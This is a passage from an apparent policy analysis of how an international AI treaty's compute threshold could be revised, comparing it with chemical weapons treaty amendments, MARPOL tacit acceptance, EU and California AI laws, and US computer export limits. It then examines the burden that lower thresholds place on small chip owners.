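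Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article XV Amendments*, a formal amendment needs the votes of a majority of all parties, with none against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A change to the chemical lists is simpler:

- A party sends a proposal to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose Director-General evaluates it within 60 days.
- The OPCW's Executive Council, a group of member states, makes a recommendation within 90 days.
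- If the council recommends the change, it stands unless a party objects within another 90 days.
- The change normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after the OPCW notifies them of its approval.

A single objection sends a proposal to the conference of all parties, which can still put it to a vote.

The parties first changed the lists after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War, and it was not on any of the lists. According to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed on 16 October 2018 to add two families of chemicals to the most strictly controlled list, and the Executive Council recommended the addition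 on 14 January 2019.

Russia made a rival proposal with five families. Many delegations accepted four of them but doubted that the fifth met the criteria, and in February the Executive Council voted the proposal down. The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) describes what followed. On 9 April, Russia objected to the council's decision on the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to its decision on the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the conference in November. Meanwhile, Russia suggested changes to its fifth family, and the United States and Britain responded favourably.

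On 27 November 2019, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The decision took a few seconds, according to the CWC Coalition's *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019). Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia changed its position once other states accepted its proposal. The new entries were to take effect on 7 June 2020, according to Costanzi Research.

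That was 600 days after the first proposal. Without an objection, the procedure would have taken about a year. If training efficiency triples annually, it would grow almost threefold in that time and sixfold in 600 days, so even an unopposed revision would be too slow for an AI treaty. The evidence was also unusually good. OPCW missions had confirmed the identity of the chemical used in Salisbury, but experts on AI would often have to infer a secret training method from indirect signs.

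Still, Russia could only delay the change, because the conference could have voted if the states had failed to agree. In June 2018, it had voted to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks, although several states were opposed. The MIRI draft provides for no later vote, so an objection from the United States or China is enough to block a change.

The vote made later agreements harder to reach. The CWC Coalition reports that the parties then failed to agree by consensus on a budget that included money for the new investigations. The review conference that November also ended without an agreed final report, mainly because of the same dispute. An AI treaty that let its members outvote the United States or China might get its new threshold but lose a government whose participation it needs.

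### Tacit acceptance in shipping

Shipping law makes a change harder to block. *Article 16* (1973) of the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL) lets two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt an amendment. For most technical amendments, the parties then have at least ten months to object. The amendment fails only if at least a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise, it takes effect six months after the objection period ends. Lawyers call this tacit acceptance because a government that does not object is treated as having accepted the change.

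Amendments routinely take effect this way. The University of Oregon's *Amendments To the Appendix to Annex V* records a change that took effect on 1 August 2005 after no party had objected. When the IMO, the United Nations shipping agency, adopted rules for collecting data on ships' fuel consumption, it announced that they would be accepted on 1 September 2017 unless enough parties objected, and would take effect on 1 March 2018. Shipowners could therefore start preparing before the objection period ended.

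The table compares the procedures. The last column assumes that training efficiency triples each year.

| Procedure | If nobody responds | Who can block it | Time from proposal to effect, without objections | Growth in training efficiency in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency change | It lapses after 30 days | Either council member | None | None |
| MIRI draft, ordinary change | Unclear | Either council member | Not stated | – |
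| Chemical Weapons Convention, change to a list | It stands | One party can force a decision by the conference | About a year | 3-fold |
| MARPOL, tacit acceptance | It stands | A third of the parties, or those with half the world's tonnage | At least 22 months | 7.5-fold |

MARPOL's 22 months include a required six months for the parties to study a proposal before they discuss it. An AI treaty could shorten every stage, for instance by allowing two weeks for study and 30 days for objections.

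Under MARPOL, a state that declares that it does not accept an amendment is not bound by it. That rule would be harder to borrow for an AI treaty. One country's refusal may do limited harm when the amendment concerns fuel records, but a hardware threshold would fail if the United States or China could exempt itself.

The other feature is the weighting by tonnage. The obvious equivalent for an AI treaty is computing power, so that states with half of the world's AI chips could block a change. If the United States had more than half, it could block any cut on its own, while China would need allies to do so. China would be unlikely to accept that, and giving each country its own veto to satisfy both would reproduce MIRI's design.

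### Who would the experts be?

The technical body would need people who understand how developers train leading models. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, and the treaty would restrict their work. Many of the best candidates would come from American or Chinese AI companies, so they would know the newest methods, but the rival government might not trust them.

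The draft already requires both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve each monitored training run. The technical body could likewise ask experts from both countries to sign each finding on training efficiency. A joint finding would be hard for either government to dismiss. But if one expert could prevent a finding by refusing to sign, either government could use its expert to block a change before it reached the council.

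The experts would have excellent data on monitored runs. Developers would have to show them the training code and data, estimate the computation in advance, and provide copies of the model on request, including versions saved during training. Researchers who estimate training efficiency today rarely have all of this. But the experts would learn little about secret progress elsewhere from runs limited to approved methods.

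Evidence of secret progress would come from interviews, whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies. The draft gives the technical body no intelligence service. Scher and colleagues say requiring one would be unprecedented, and they consider it unnecessary because governments already have strong reasons to watch for secret AI projects. The case for a lower threshold might therefore rest on American intelligence about a Chinese laboratory, or Chinese intelligence about an American one. The government under suspicion could veto the change, and the government that supplied the intelligence might refuse to reveal its sources.

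The technical body would often have to ask governments to accept a conclusion without seeing all the evidence. Under Article XIII, governments may receive summaries of the tests, but they cannot examine a model that someone else trained unless its owner agrees. The body also could not safely publish the details of a much more efficient training method, because secret developers could copy it.

The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported that chlorine had been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. States that blamed Syria for chemical attacks supported the mission, while states that rejected the accusations called its process flawed. The CWC Coalition points out that investigators have to keep some of their work secret, which can lead to speculation and disinformation.

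A government that wanted to delay a cut could cite a respectable estimate that suited it, without accusing the experts of bias. The main estimates of training efficiency gains range from 3x to 60x a year, so the thresholds they imply differ by a factor of 20 after one year. An honest panel might well split over such a range, and the government could ask for further study each time.

Experts can also disagree about what to count. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. Most estimates include only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. If a developer shifts computation from pre-training to generating data, its training looks more efficient by the narrower count, even if the total has not changed. A treaty could prevent some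 of these disputes by fixing the tests and the counting rule before anyone knows which government they will favour.

### How AI laws delegate revision

Article 51 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires the European Commission to amend the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which updates details of a law without new legislation. Under Article 97, the delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months.

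Once the Commission has acted, a change therefore takes effect unless there is an objection, but the Commission has no deadline for acting. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that by April experts and EU governments had called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

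Article 51 doesn't specify whether technical progress should raise the threshold or lower it. Larger training runs are a reason to raise it if the aim is to regulate only the leading models, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to regulate every model above a certain level of ability. A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by stating what the experts must hold constant, such as the level of ability a model could reach if trained on 16 H100s for two years with the methods known when the parties signed.

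California's SB 53 gives its experts less power but a firmer timetable. From the start of 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including that of a frontier model, which uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The legislature has to pass any change, so the threshold stays the same if lawmakers ignore the advice.

A treaty could combine the better features of the two laws. The technical body would have to recommend a threshold on a fixed date each quarter, as California's department must do each year. The recommendation would take effect unless a council member objected, as in the EU. This would address delay by the experts and inattention by governments, but a council member could still deliberately block a revision.

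### Combining experts with a schedule or an index

A veto is most damaging when it leaves the old threshold in place, so a treaty could let governments keep their vetoes but specify a different outcome when they use them.

The treaty could halve the threshold every year unless the experts recommend another number and the council accepts it. A veto would then leave the scheduled cut in place. The United States or China could still block a larger cut, but neither could freeze the threshold alone. The experts and the council could also correct the schedule if its forecast of training efficiency turned out to be wrong, as the Montreal Protocol's parties did with their dates for phasing out CFCs.

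The treaty could let the experts make small corrections without asking the council, for example by setting any threshold between half and twice the scheduled one. After two years, the scheduled threshold would be 4 H100-equivalents, so the experts could choose anything from 2 to 8. That would match annual efficiency gains of about 1.4x to 2.8x, but not 3x or 6x. The range is too narrow because forecasting errors compound each year, while the permitted range stays at half to twice the schedule.

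Limits on each step would work better. If the experts could divide the threshold by any number from 1 to 4 each year, they could leave a threshold of 16 unchanged or lower it to as little as 1 over two years. This would keep up with steady gains of up to 4x a year. For a sudden jump, such as the 7.2-fold gain that one study attributes to the transformer, they would need two annual steps or the council's approval for a larger cut.

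Giving the experts more power would also make appointments more contentious. In the MIRI draft, the council chooses the Director-General by consensus, so one government could keep the post empty. If the experts' powers lapsed during a vacancy, that government could in effect veto their revisions. The scheduled cuts should therefore continue without a Director-General, and a deputy should be able to adjust them.

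An index could work in a similar way. A formula would lower the threshold each quarter according to measured gains in training efficiency, and the experts could suspend the formula if they found that developers had distorted the test results. Governments that wanted a loose threshold would press for an unlimited suspension, because it would freeze the threshold. The treaty could therefore limit each suspension to one quarter and then apply the same default cut it uses when the measurement fails.

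Drafters could also reverse the emergency rule, so that an emergency cut would remain in force until the council agreed to undo it. One government could then preserve a mistaken cut indefinitely, just as it can now preserve an outdated threshold. An unnecessary cut from 16 to 8 would bring more universities and small companies under inspection. But if a justified cut lapsed, someone might secretly train the kind of model that the treaty exists to prevent. For anyone who shares MIRI's fears, the second mistake is much worse, so the cut should stand by default. To restrain an overzealous Director-General, the treaty could limit emergency cuts to half the existing threshold and end them after a year unless the council renewed them.

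Automatic cuts would still depend on governments staying in the treaty. The MIRI draft lets a state leave with 12 months' notice, but the state must first give up its covered clusters or have them permanently disabled. If that rule held, a government would lose far more by leaving than by vetoing a change. Automatic cuts would then be hard to escape, and the United States and China might refuse to agree to them for that reason.

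## What happened when the United States revised its computer export thresholds?

The United States has revised performance limits on computers for longer than any other government. Its export rules differ from a treaty because they govern sales abroad rather than possession. An American university could own a computer of any speed. The limit only determined which computers a company needed a government licence to export, and to which countries.

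*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control about ten of the fastest computers by name, without a published performance threshold. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a limit of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which the Commerce Department published in February 1992. Officials calculated a computer's MTOPS from its design and adjusted for the length of the numbers it worked on, much as they now do for a chip's total processing performance (TPP).

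The table shows how the limit changed from there. It draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, and *Export Controls* (2002), by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office). From 1996, the rules sorted countries into four tiers, from close allies to embargoed states. The later figures are for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Where civilian and military buyers had different limits, the table gives the civilian one.

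| Rule or announcement | Limit | Increase | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | 195 MTOPS | – | 2 years |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 7.7-fold | 1 year 11 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 4.7-fold | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8-fold | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 1.6-fold | 7 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 1.4-fold | 4 months |
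| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 3-fold | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 2.2-fold | 4 years 1 month |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure | About 5 years |

Every revision raised the export limit. It grew almost a thousandfold in ten years, equivalent to doubling every year, but the growth was uneven. After keeping the limit unchanged for three and a half years, the government raised it five times in 30 months, by a factor of 27 in all.

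### What pushed the limit up

Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export threshold. By 1985, the Commerce Department had given up controlling the first personal computers, because manufacturers in many countries were selling small machines by the million. In early 1993, an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made powerful desktop workstations, challenged President Clinton to raise the limit because her company's products now exceeded it, and a year later he did. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Exporting them would have required a licence under the 1994 limit.

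The government loosened the limit because it could no longer keep such computers from its rivals, even though they were still useful for designing weapons. The designers of the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter plane, had used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, at most a sixth of what a 2004 desktop could do.

Computer companies also argued that foreign competitors would make any sale the rules prevented. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found little evidence of this. Three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, but two of them reported no sales to tier 3 countries, and the third did not supply usable data. A German company and a British one competed mainly within Europe. Japan, Germany and Britain all had export controls similar to the American ones.

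The case for the 190,000 MTOPS limit used the same argument. In a report to Congress, President Bush predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies as makers. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys, an American company, was producing such a server. Others planned to start later or not at all, because they saw too little software and too few customers for it. Defence officials told GAO that the prediction had come from the industry.

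A stronger reason for loosening the limit was that it applied to each machine separately, so a buyer could import many slower computers without a licence and link them into a faster one. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts when the limit was 28,000. One such cluster was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

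It was less clear how well a home-made cluster could replace a supercomputer. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because their owners had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software does automatically. In October 2001, a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. The State Department still defended the 190,000 limit, arguing that clusters had made effective control impossible.

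The MIRI draft avoids much of this problem, because its threshold applies to a whole cluster and not to each machine.

### The 1995 study of where a limit can work

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned the study by Goodman and colleagues to give the choice of limit a firmer basis. The researchers reasoned that a workable limit must lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest computers that are already too common to control, since a limit below that burdens sellers without stopping buyers. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding military task that is still out of a rival's reach, since a higher limit lets through the machines it is meant to stop. If the lower bound rises past the upper one, no limit will work.

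To estimate the lower bound, the researchers considered each computer's size, how many units had been sold, how easily an owner could upgrade it and how many dealers handled it. They assumed that a new model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. From this they estimated a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995, and they expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

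For the upper bound, the researchers interviewed people who used computers for military work. Many research and development tasks started at around 7,000 MTOPS. Another group of applications, including detailed weather forecasts for military operations and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at around 10,000. On these figures, the usable range would disappear by about 1997 for research tasks and by 2000 for military operations. The researchers suspected that most military applications were already possible on uncontrollable machines, or soon would be.

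They recommended a review at least once a year, using an open method that others could repeat. They observed that governments tended to put off reviews until industry pressure was intense. The pause after 1996 and the rush of increases from 1999 fit that description.

The evidence behind the numbers was thin. The researchers had only about three months and gave little attention to clusters of separate computers. GAO criticised them for calling machines uncontrollable without calculating what control would cost. For instance, the researchers suggested that a computer model might become difficult to track after 200 to several thousand sales. They also did not assess what China, Russia or others could do with faster computers, because the government did not collect the necessary data.

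The government used the study selectively. It set the civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS, close to the upper bound, but required a licence for military buyers starting at 2,000, well below what the researchers thought anyone could enforce. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had arrived at 2,000. The two limits also required exporters to work out which customers were civilian, which was particularly difficult in China. The government dropped the distinction in 2000.

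An AI treaty's threshold would also have a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound would be the smallest cluster that inspectors can reliably find, and the upper bound would be the smallest cluster that can train a dangerous model. In the 1990s, the range closed because the lower bound rose, but with AI, more efficient training also lowers the upper bound.

### Review by Congress

After the 1996 loosening, computers reached China and Russia without licenses, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty over the sales and paid an $8.5 million fine. Congress had meanwhile tightened the export procedure in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, which it passed in November 1997.

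The law required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, State or Energy Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise the notification level, but the change took effect only six months after he had justified it in a report to Congress. The report had to cover three subjects:

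- how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one
- all the significant military uses of such computers
- the effect of those uses on national security

The waiting period slowed changes less than it might appear, because it applied only to the notification level, not to the licence limit. In August 2000, the licence limit for tier 3 rose immediately to 28,000 MTOPS, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. In October 2000, Congress cut the notice period to 60 days. President Bush announced the 190,000 limit 60 days before it took effect on 3 March 2002 (Bureau of Export Administration, 2002).

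GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate. The two from 2000 discussed only some military uses and did not mention that clusters already exceeded the new limits. The report on the 190,000 limit said little about what a rival could do with the computers that were no longer restricted, although machines at or below that level met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The report argued that the computers would be of little use to countries without the relevant experience, but did not discuss China or Russia, which had it. Defence officials told GAO they had based the limit on the market and on what they believed they could control.

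The Defense Department argued, reasonably, that it could not list every military use when both the uses and the computers were changing so quickly. The old limit was also stopping few sales. In 2001, the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15. GAO showed that the government had loosened the limit without demonstrating that this was safe, but not that loosening it did harm.

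Congress did not stop any of the increases, and the law set no penalty for a poor justification. A treaty that only required the technical body to give reasons for a new threshold might work no better. It would also need to keep the old threshold, or a scheduled cut, in force until the reasons cover every required point.

The law also required officials to inspect computers after delivery, and by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections. According to the Commerce Department, the backlog included computers that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. An outdated limit meant officials still had to inspect these computers, and China's government controlled when they could visit.

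### A new measure in 2006

MTOPS stayed in use for years after it had stopped being useful. In 1995, Goodman and colleagues pointed out that it ignored communication between computers, which mattered for many military tasks. By 2000, government experts and industry representatives agreed that it was outdated and invalid because it did not work for new processor designs or clusters. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because there was no meaningful standard, but the 1998 law required him to keep them.

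The law also named MTOPS as the unit, and the Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the statute. GAO had recommended a panel of experts in December 2000, and the Commerce Department convened one in 2004. In December 2005, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls by consensus, agreed to its proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the new measure to American rules in April 2006 with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

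The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only additions and multiplications of numbers with 64 bits or more:

Adjusted Peak Performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in trillions of operations a second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and 0.3 for other processors. A limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed 2.5 trillion operations a second from ordinary processors but only 0.83 trillion from vector processors. The government wanted to separate purpose-built supercomputers from machines that anyone could buy.

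The change of unit also loosened the limit. Since 2002, the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers above 190,000 MTOPS for export to tier 3 countries, with extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that 28 of them would have needed no licence under the new limit. Officials had compared several possible limits but kept no record of why they chose 0.75. They had also relied on a public list of the world's fastest computers whose entries came from the owners. If a treaty changes its unit, the parties should publish what the old and new thresholds would each cover, so that everyone can see whether the new one is looser.

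An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government instead kept deciding each revision separately, in occasional jumps. Even an agreed revision could be slow. Wassenaar members decided to raise the Adjusted Peak Performance limit in December 2009, but the president's report on the change did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to a rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

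### The AI chip rules of 2022 and 2023

A measure based on 64-bit arithmetic is a poor guide to the performance of AI chips, which mostly use shorter numbers. In October 2022, BIS therefore introduced a separate limit for chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated in essentially the same way as TPP, and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Large training runs need both capabilities because thousands of chips have to share their results continually.

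Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions for control, with a TPP of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it added the H800, which had the H100's full TPP but less than half its connection speed. The H800's TPP was more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it freely because its connection speed was below the other threshold.

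In October 2023, BIS dropped the connection test and required a licence for any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. To stop manufacturers from dividing a powerful chip into several weaker ones, the rule also introduced a limit on performance density (TPP per square millimetre of chip). A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Cutting an H100 into nine equal pieces would give each a TPP of about 1,760, below the 4,800 limit, but each would still have a density of 19, so the rule would cover every piece. A further set of limits covered chips with lower densities, with somewhat lighter conditions for some destinations.

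| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence under 2022 rule | Licence under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its TPP was 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. It had a fast connection to other chips, which the rule no longer restricted, and could move data to and from its memory faster than the H100. Its low TPP made it weak for training, but its fast memory made it good for running finished models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 too, then agreed within months to grant licences.

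The 2023 rule also covered Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. It had a TPP of about 5,300 at its highest setting but no fast connection to other chips, so the 2022 rule had not covered it. Under the 2023 rule, its TPP alone was enough to require a licence for export to China, and Nvidia produced a slightly slower version, the RTX 4090 D, that did not need one.

A treaty could avoid the mistake of 2022 by covering any hardware that meets at least one of its tests. The MIRI draft does this with its computing and memory thresholds. Slowing the connection between chips, as Nvidia did, would not help an owner avoid the rules, because the draft counts chips in the same place together anyway. The draft also doesn't need a test for performance density, because splitting an H100 into nine pieces wouldn't change the total.

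### The number or the measure

Under MTOPS, the numerical limits became outdated before the measure itself did, and half of the eight limits lasted a year or less. Because the number was easy to change, officials kept changing it and continued to use MTOPS until 2006, although researchers had faulted the measure in 1995. For AI chips, the first problem was what the rules measured. The 2023 revision kept the figure of 4,800 but dropped the connection test, which had lost its effect within weeks and lasted only a year.

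The difference probably came from the kinds of companies each rule affected. In the 1990s, computers were getting faster across the industry, and most manufacturers had no need to design around a limit that the government would soon raise. In 2022, one company dominated the market for AI chips, had a great deal of revenue at stake in China, and could comply by altering a single feature of an existing product. A treaty would probably face both an outdated number and products designed around the measure. The drafters should therefore make the measure as easy to revise as the number, and avoid naming the unit in any provision that only a formal amendment can change.

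The export record is a poor guide to how a treaty would lower its threshold. Every MTOPS revision raised the threshold, and the 2023 rule tightened the controls by removing a condition without changing the main threshold. No American government has had to cut a computer limit year after year to keep up with better training methods. Exporters would have resisted such cuts, and a treaty would also face resistance from domestic hardware owners, whom export rules don't restrict.

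The United States could also act without other countries' consent. When it raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in 2002, the other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000, and State Department officials worried that the move would make later agreements harder. By December 2005, the group's common limit was also 190,000. Under the MIRI draft, a government could not loosen its threshold on its own and wait for the others to follow.

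Export rules also have little effect on hardware that has already left the country. The 2023 rule stopped new sales of the A800 and H800, but the chips Nvidia had already delivered stayed in Chinese data centres. Fourteen months later, in December 2024, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it said it had trained on 2,048 H800s, 128 times the MIRI draft's threshold.

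## What happens when a lower threshold covers hardware people already own?

Suppose a university department owns two servers with eight H100s each, for a total of 16 chips, the most that the MIRI draft exempts. If the parties cut the threshold to 8, the treaty would cover both servers. A department with only one server would still be exempt, because its eight chips do not exceed the new threshold. If the parties cut the threshold below 8, the treaty would cover every standard H100 server.

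If training efficiency triples every year and the parties cut the threshold to match, it will pass 8 in less than eight months.

The draft expresses its computing and memory limits in H100s, so lowering the threshold would lower both. Older chips have a lot of memory relative to their speed, so memory often determines whether the treaty covers them. The table shows what three thresholds would cover.

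| Hardware in one place | H100-equivalents | Memory (GB) | Covered at 16 | Covered at 8 | Covered at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100s with 40 GB each | 2.5 | 320 | No | No | No |
| 8 H100s | 8 | 640 | No | No | Yes |
| 8 H200s | 8 | 1,128 | No | Yes, by memory | Yes |
| 32 A100s with 40 GB each | 10 | 1,280 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 108 V100s (a 2017 chip) | 14 | At least 1,728 | Yes, by memory | Yes | Yes |

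### Who owns machines of this size?

There is no public count of clusters this small. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, and that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That leaves about 5.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else, and much of that is in large data centres too. CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialise in AI, had about 850,000. If small owners held only 1 per cent of the world total, they would have 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 25,000 eight-chip H100 servers.

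Universities have published the most about their hardware. Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, counted about 2,200 graphics chips at eight universities and the national science agency, CSIRO. The University of Western Australia had 38, and Monash University had 490. At least eight of the nine institutions exceed the draft's memory limit, so the treaty would cover their main clusters from the start. Lowering the limit later would mostly affect separate machines that departments and laboratories had bought.

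American departments own machines of about that size. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US National Science Foundation workshop, describes researchers who test ideas on a workstation with one chip and then move to "a handful" of shared servers with eight A100s each. As the table shows, four such servers would be exempt at a threshold of 16 but covered at 8. A typical academic AI researcher could use only about four chips at a time, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

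Small firms are harder to count. Epoch AI groups companies that buy their own chips for control or data privacy with other owners it cannot break down further. A clinic that analyses scans on its own server to keep patient records on site would belong to this group, but there are no public figures on how many clinics do this.

### How the burden would fall between countries

Lowering the threshold would hardly affect the largest owners, whose data centres have thousands of chips and would already be monitored. They might even gain from it, because some small owners would give up their machines and rent computing power from the large ones instead.

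The burden on a country would depend on how its researchers and firms get computing power. If they rent it from large data centres, lowering the threshold would change little. If they own many small machines, officials would have to find each owner and arrange a place for the chips. Epoch AI does not track which countries the chips are in, so its data can't be used to rank countries by this burden.

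Small countries would also face fixed costs. The draft requires declared facilities that inspectors can reach, for example within 12 hours of an international airport. A country with 30 scattered servers would need at least one such facility and staff to run it, with few owners to share the cost. Scher and colleagues propose moving every cluster below 1,000 H100-equivalents into a manageable number of secure sites. None of the nine Australian institutions has a cluster that large, so all of them would probably have to move their chips.

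Many Chinese chip owners may have no official purchase record. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equal to between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, while official Nvidia sales since 2022 came to about 400,000. Some of these owners might fear punishment if they came forward. The Chinese government could offer an amnesty, but American officials would still have trouble checking whether it had found every owner.

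### Why a cut is harder than the first threshold

When the treaty begins, governments can present the threshold as part of a new bargain. It mostly covers large organisations with lawyers, technical staff and data centres. Each later cut adds smaller owners who were exempt when they bought their machines, and some will have chosen the size of their cluster to stay exempt.

People who already own the newly covered hardware would bear most of the burden of a lower threshold, while the risk to everyone in the world would fall slightly. A laboratory that might lose its only server has a strong reason to lobby against the change, and few members of the public would lobby for it.

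Officials may also have no list of the people affected. The draft requires governments to submit a register of covered clusters and update it every 90 days, but the register need not include smaller clusters. It asks governments only to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. The technical body would track chips made after the treaty begins, so records would mainly be missing for older chips.

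Scher and colleagues considered but rejected registering all loose chips, partly because they expect few to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the covered clusters. That reasoning makes sense while the threshold stays at 16, but after a cut to 4, governments would have to find clusters that nobody had needed to catalogue.

Advance warning of a lower threshold would give owners a reason to sell or divide their hardware before it takes effect. The draft forbids splitting a covered cluster to escape the rules, but 12 H100s are not a covered cluster until the threshold falls below 12. Their owner could sell half of them the week before the change without clearly breaking that rule. A sale to a declared facility would do no harm, but sales between small buyers would leave inspectors with more owners to find.

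### The missing deadline

The draft allows 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to register covered clusters and move them into declared facilities, but Article V sets no period for clusters that become covered later. Under a literal reading, a government would be in breach on the day the threshold was lowered if a single newly covered server was still in a university basement rather than a declared facility. The draft also sets no period for clusters newly covered by an emergency cut, which lasts only 30 days without the council's approval.

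Even the original 120 days are optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues estimate that authorities could register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters between 16 and 100. If the threshold halved every year, it would fall from 16 to 4 while officials were still looking for clusters of 16.

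Drafters could set new deadlines each time the threshold is lowered. Owners might have 30 days to register their chips and 120 days to move them, and a government that met both deadlines would not be in breach. Whether 120 days is safe depends on why the threshold was lowered. With the training methods known when the treaty began, 16 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, about a sixth of the banned amount. But if the parties lowered the threshold because a new method made training ten times as efficient, the same chips could train a model that matches a banned one in 73 days.

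For such emergencies, the treaty could order owners to switch their machines off at once and move them later. Inspectors could seal the machines if they knew where to find them. Epoch AI assumes that renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, so compensating the department for a 120-day shutdown of its 16 chips would cost about $92,000.

### What a treaty could offer owners

Grandfathering, or exempting hardware people already own, is the easiest remedy for owners to accept. The Montreal Protocol similarly let people keep their old refrigerators by restricting mainly the production of ozone-destroying chemicals. But unlike an old refrigerator, an exempt cluster can become more harmful each year, because improved methods let it train better models. Lowering the threshold would not restrict that cluster, however many times it was done. If the exemption covers everything people own on the date of a cut,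 it also encourages them to buy chips just beforehand.

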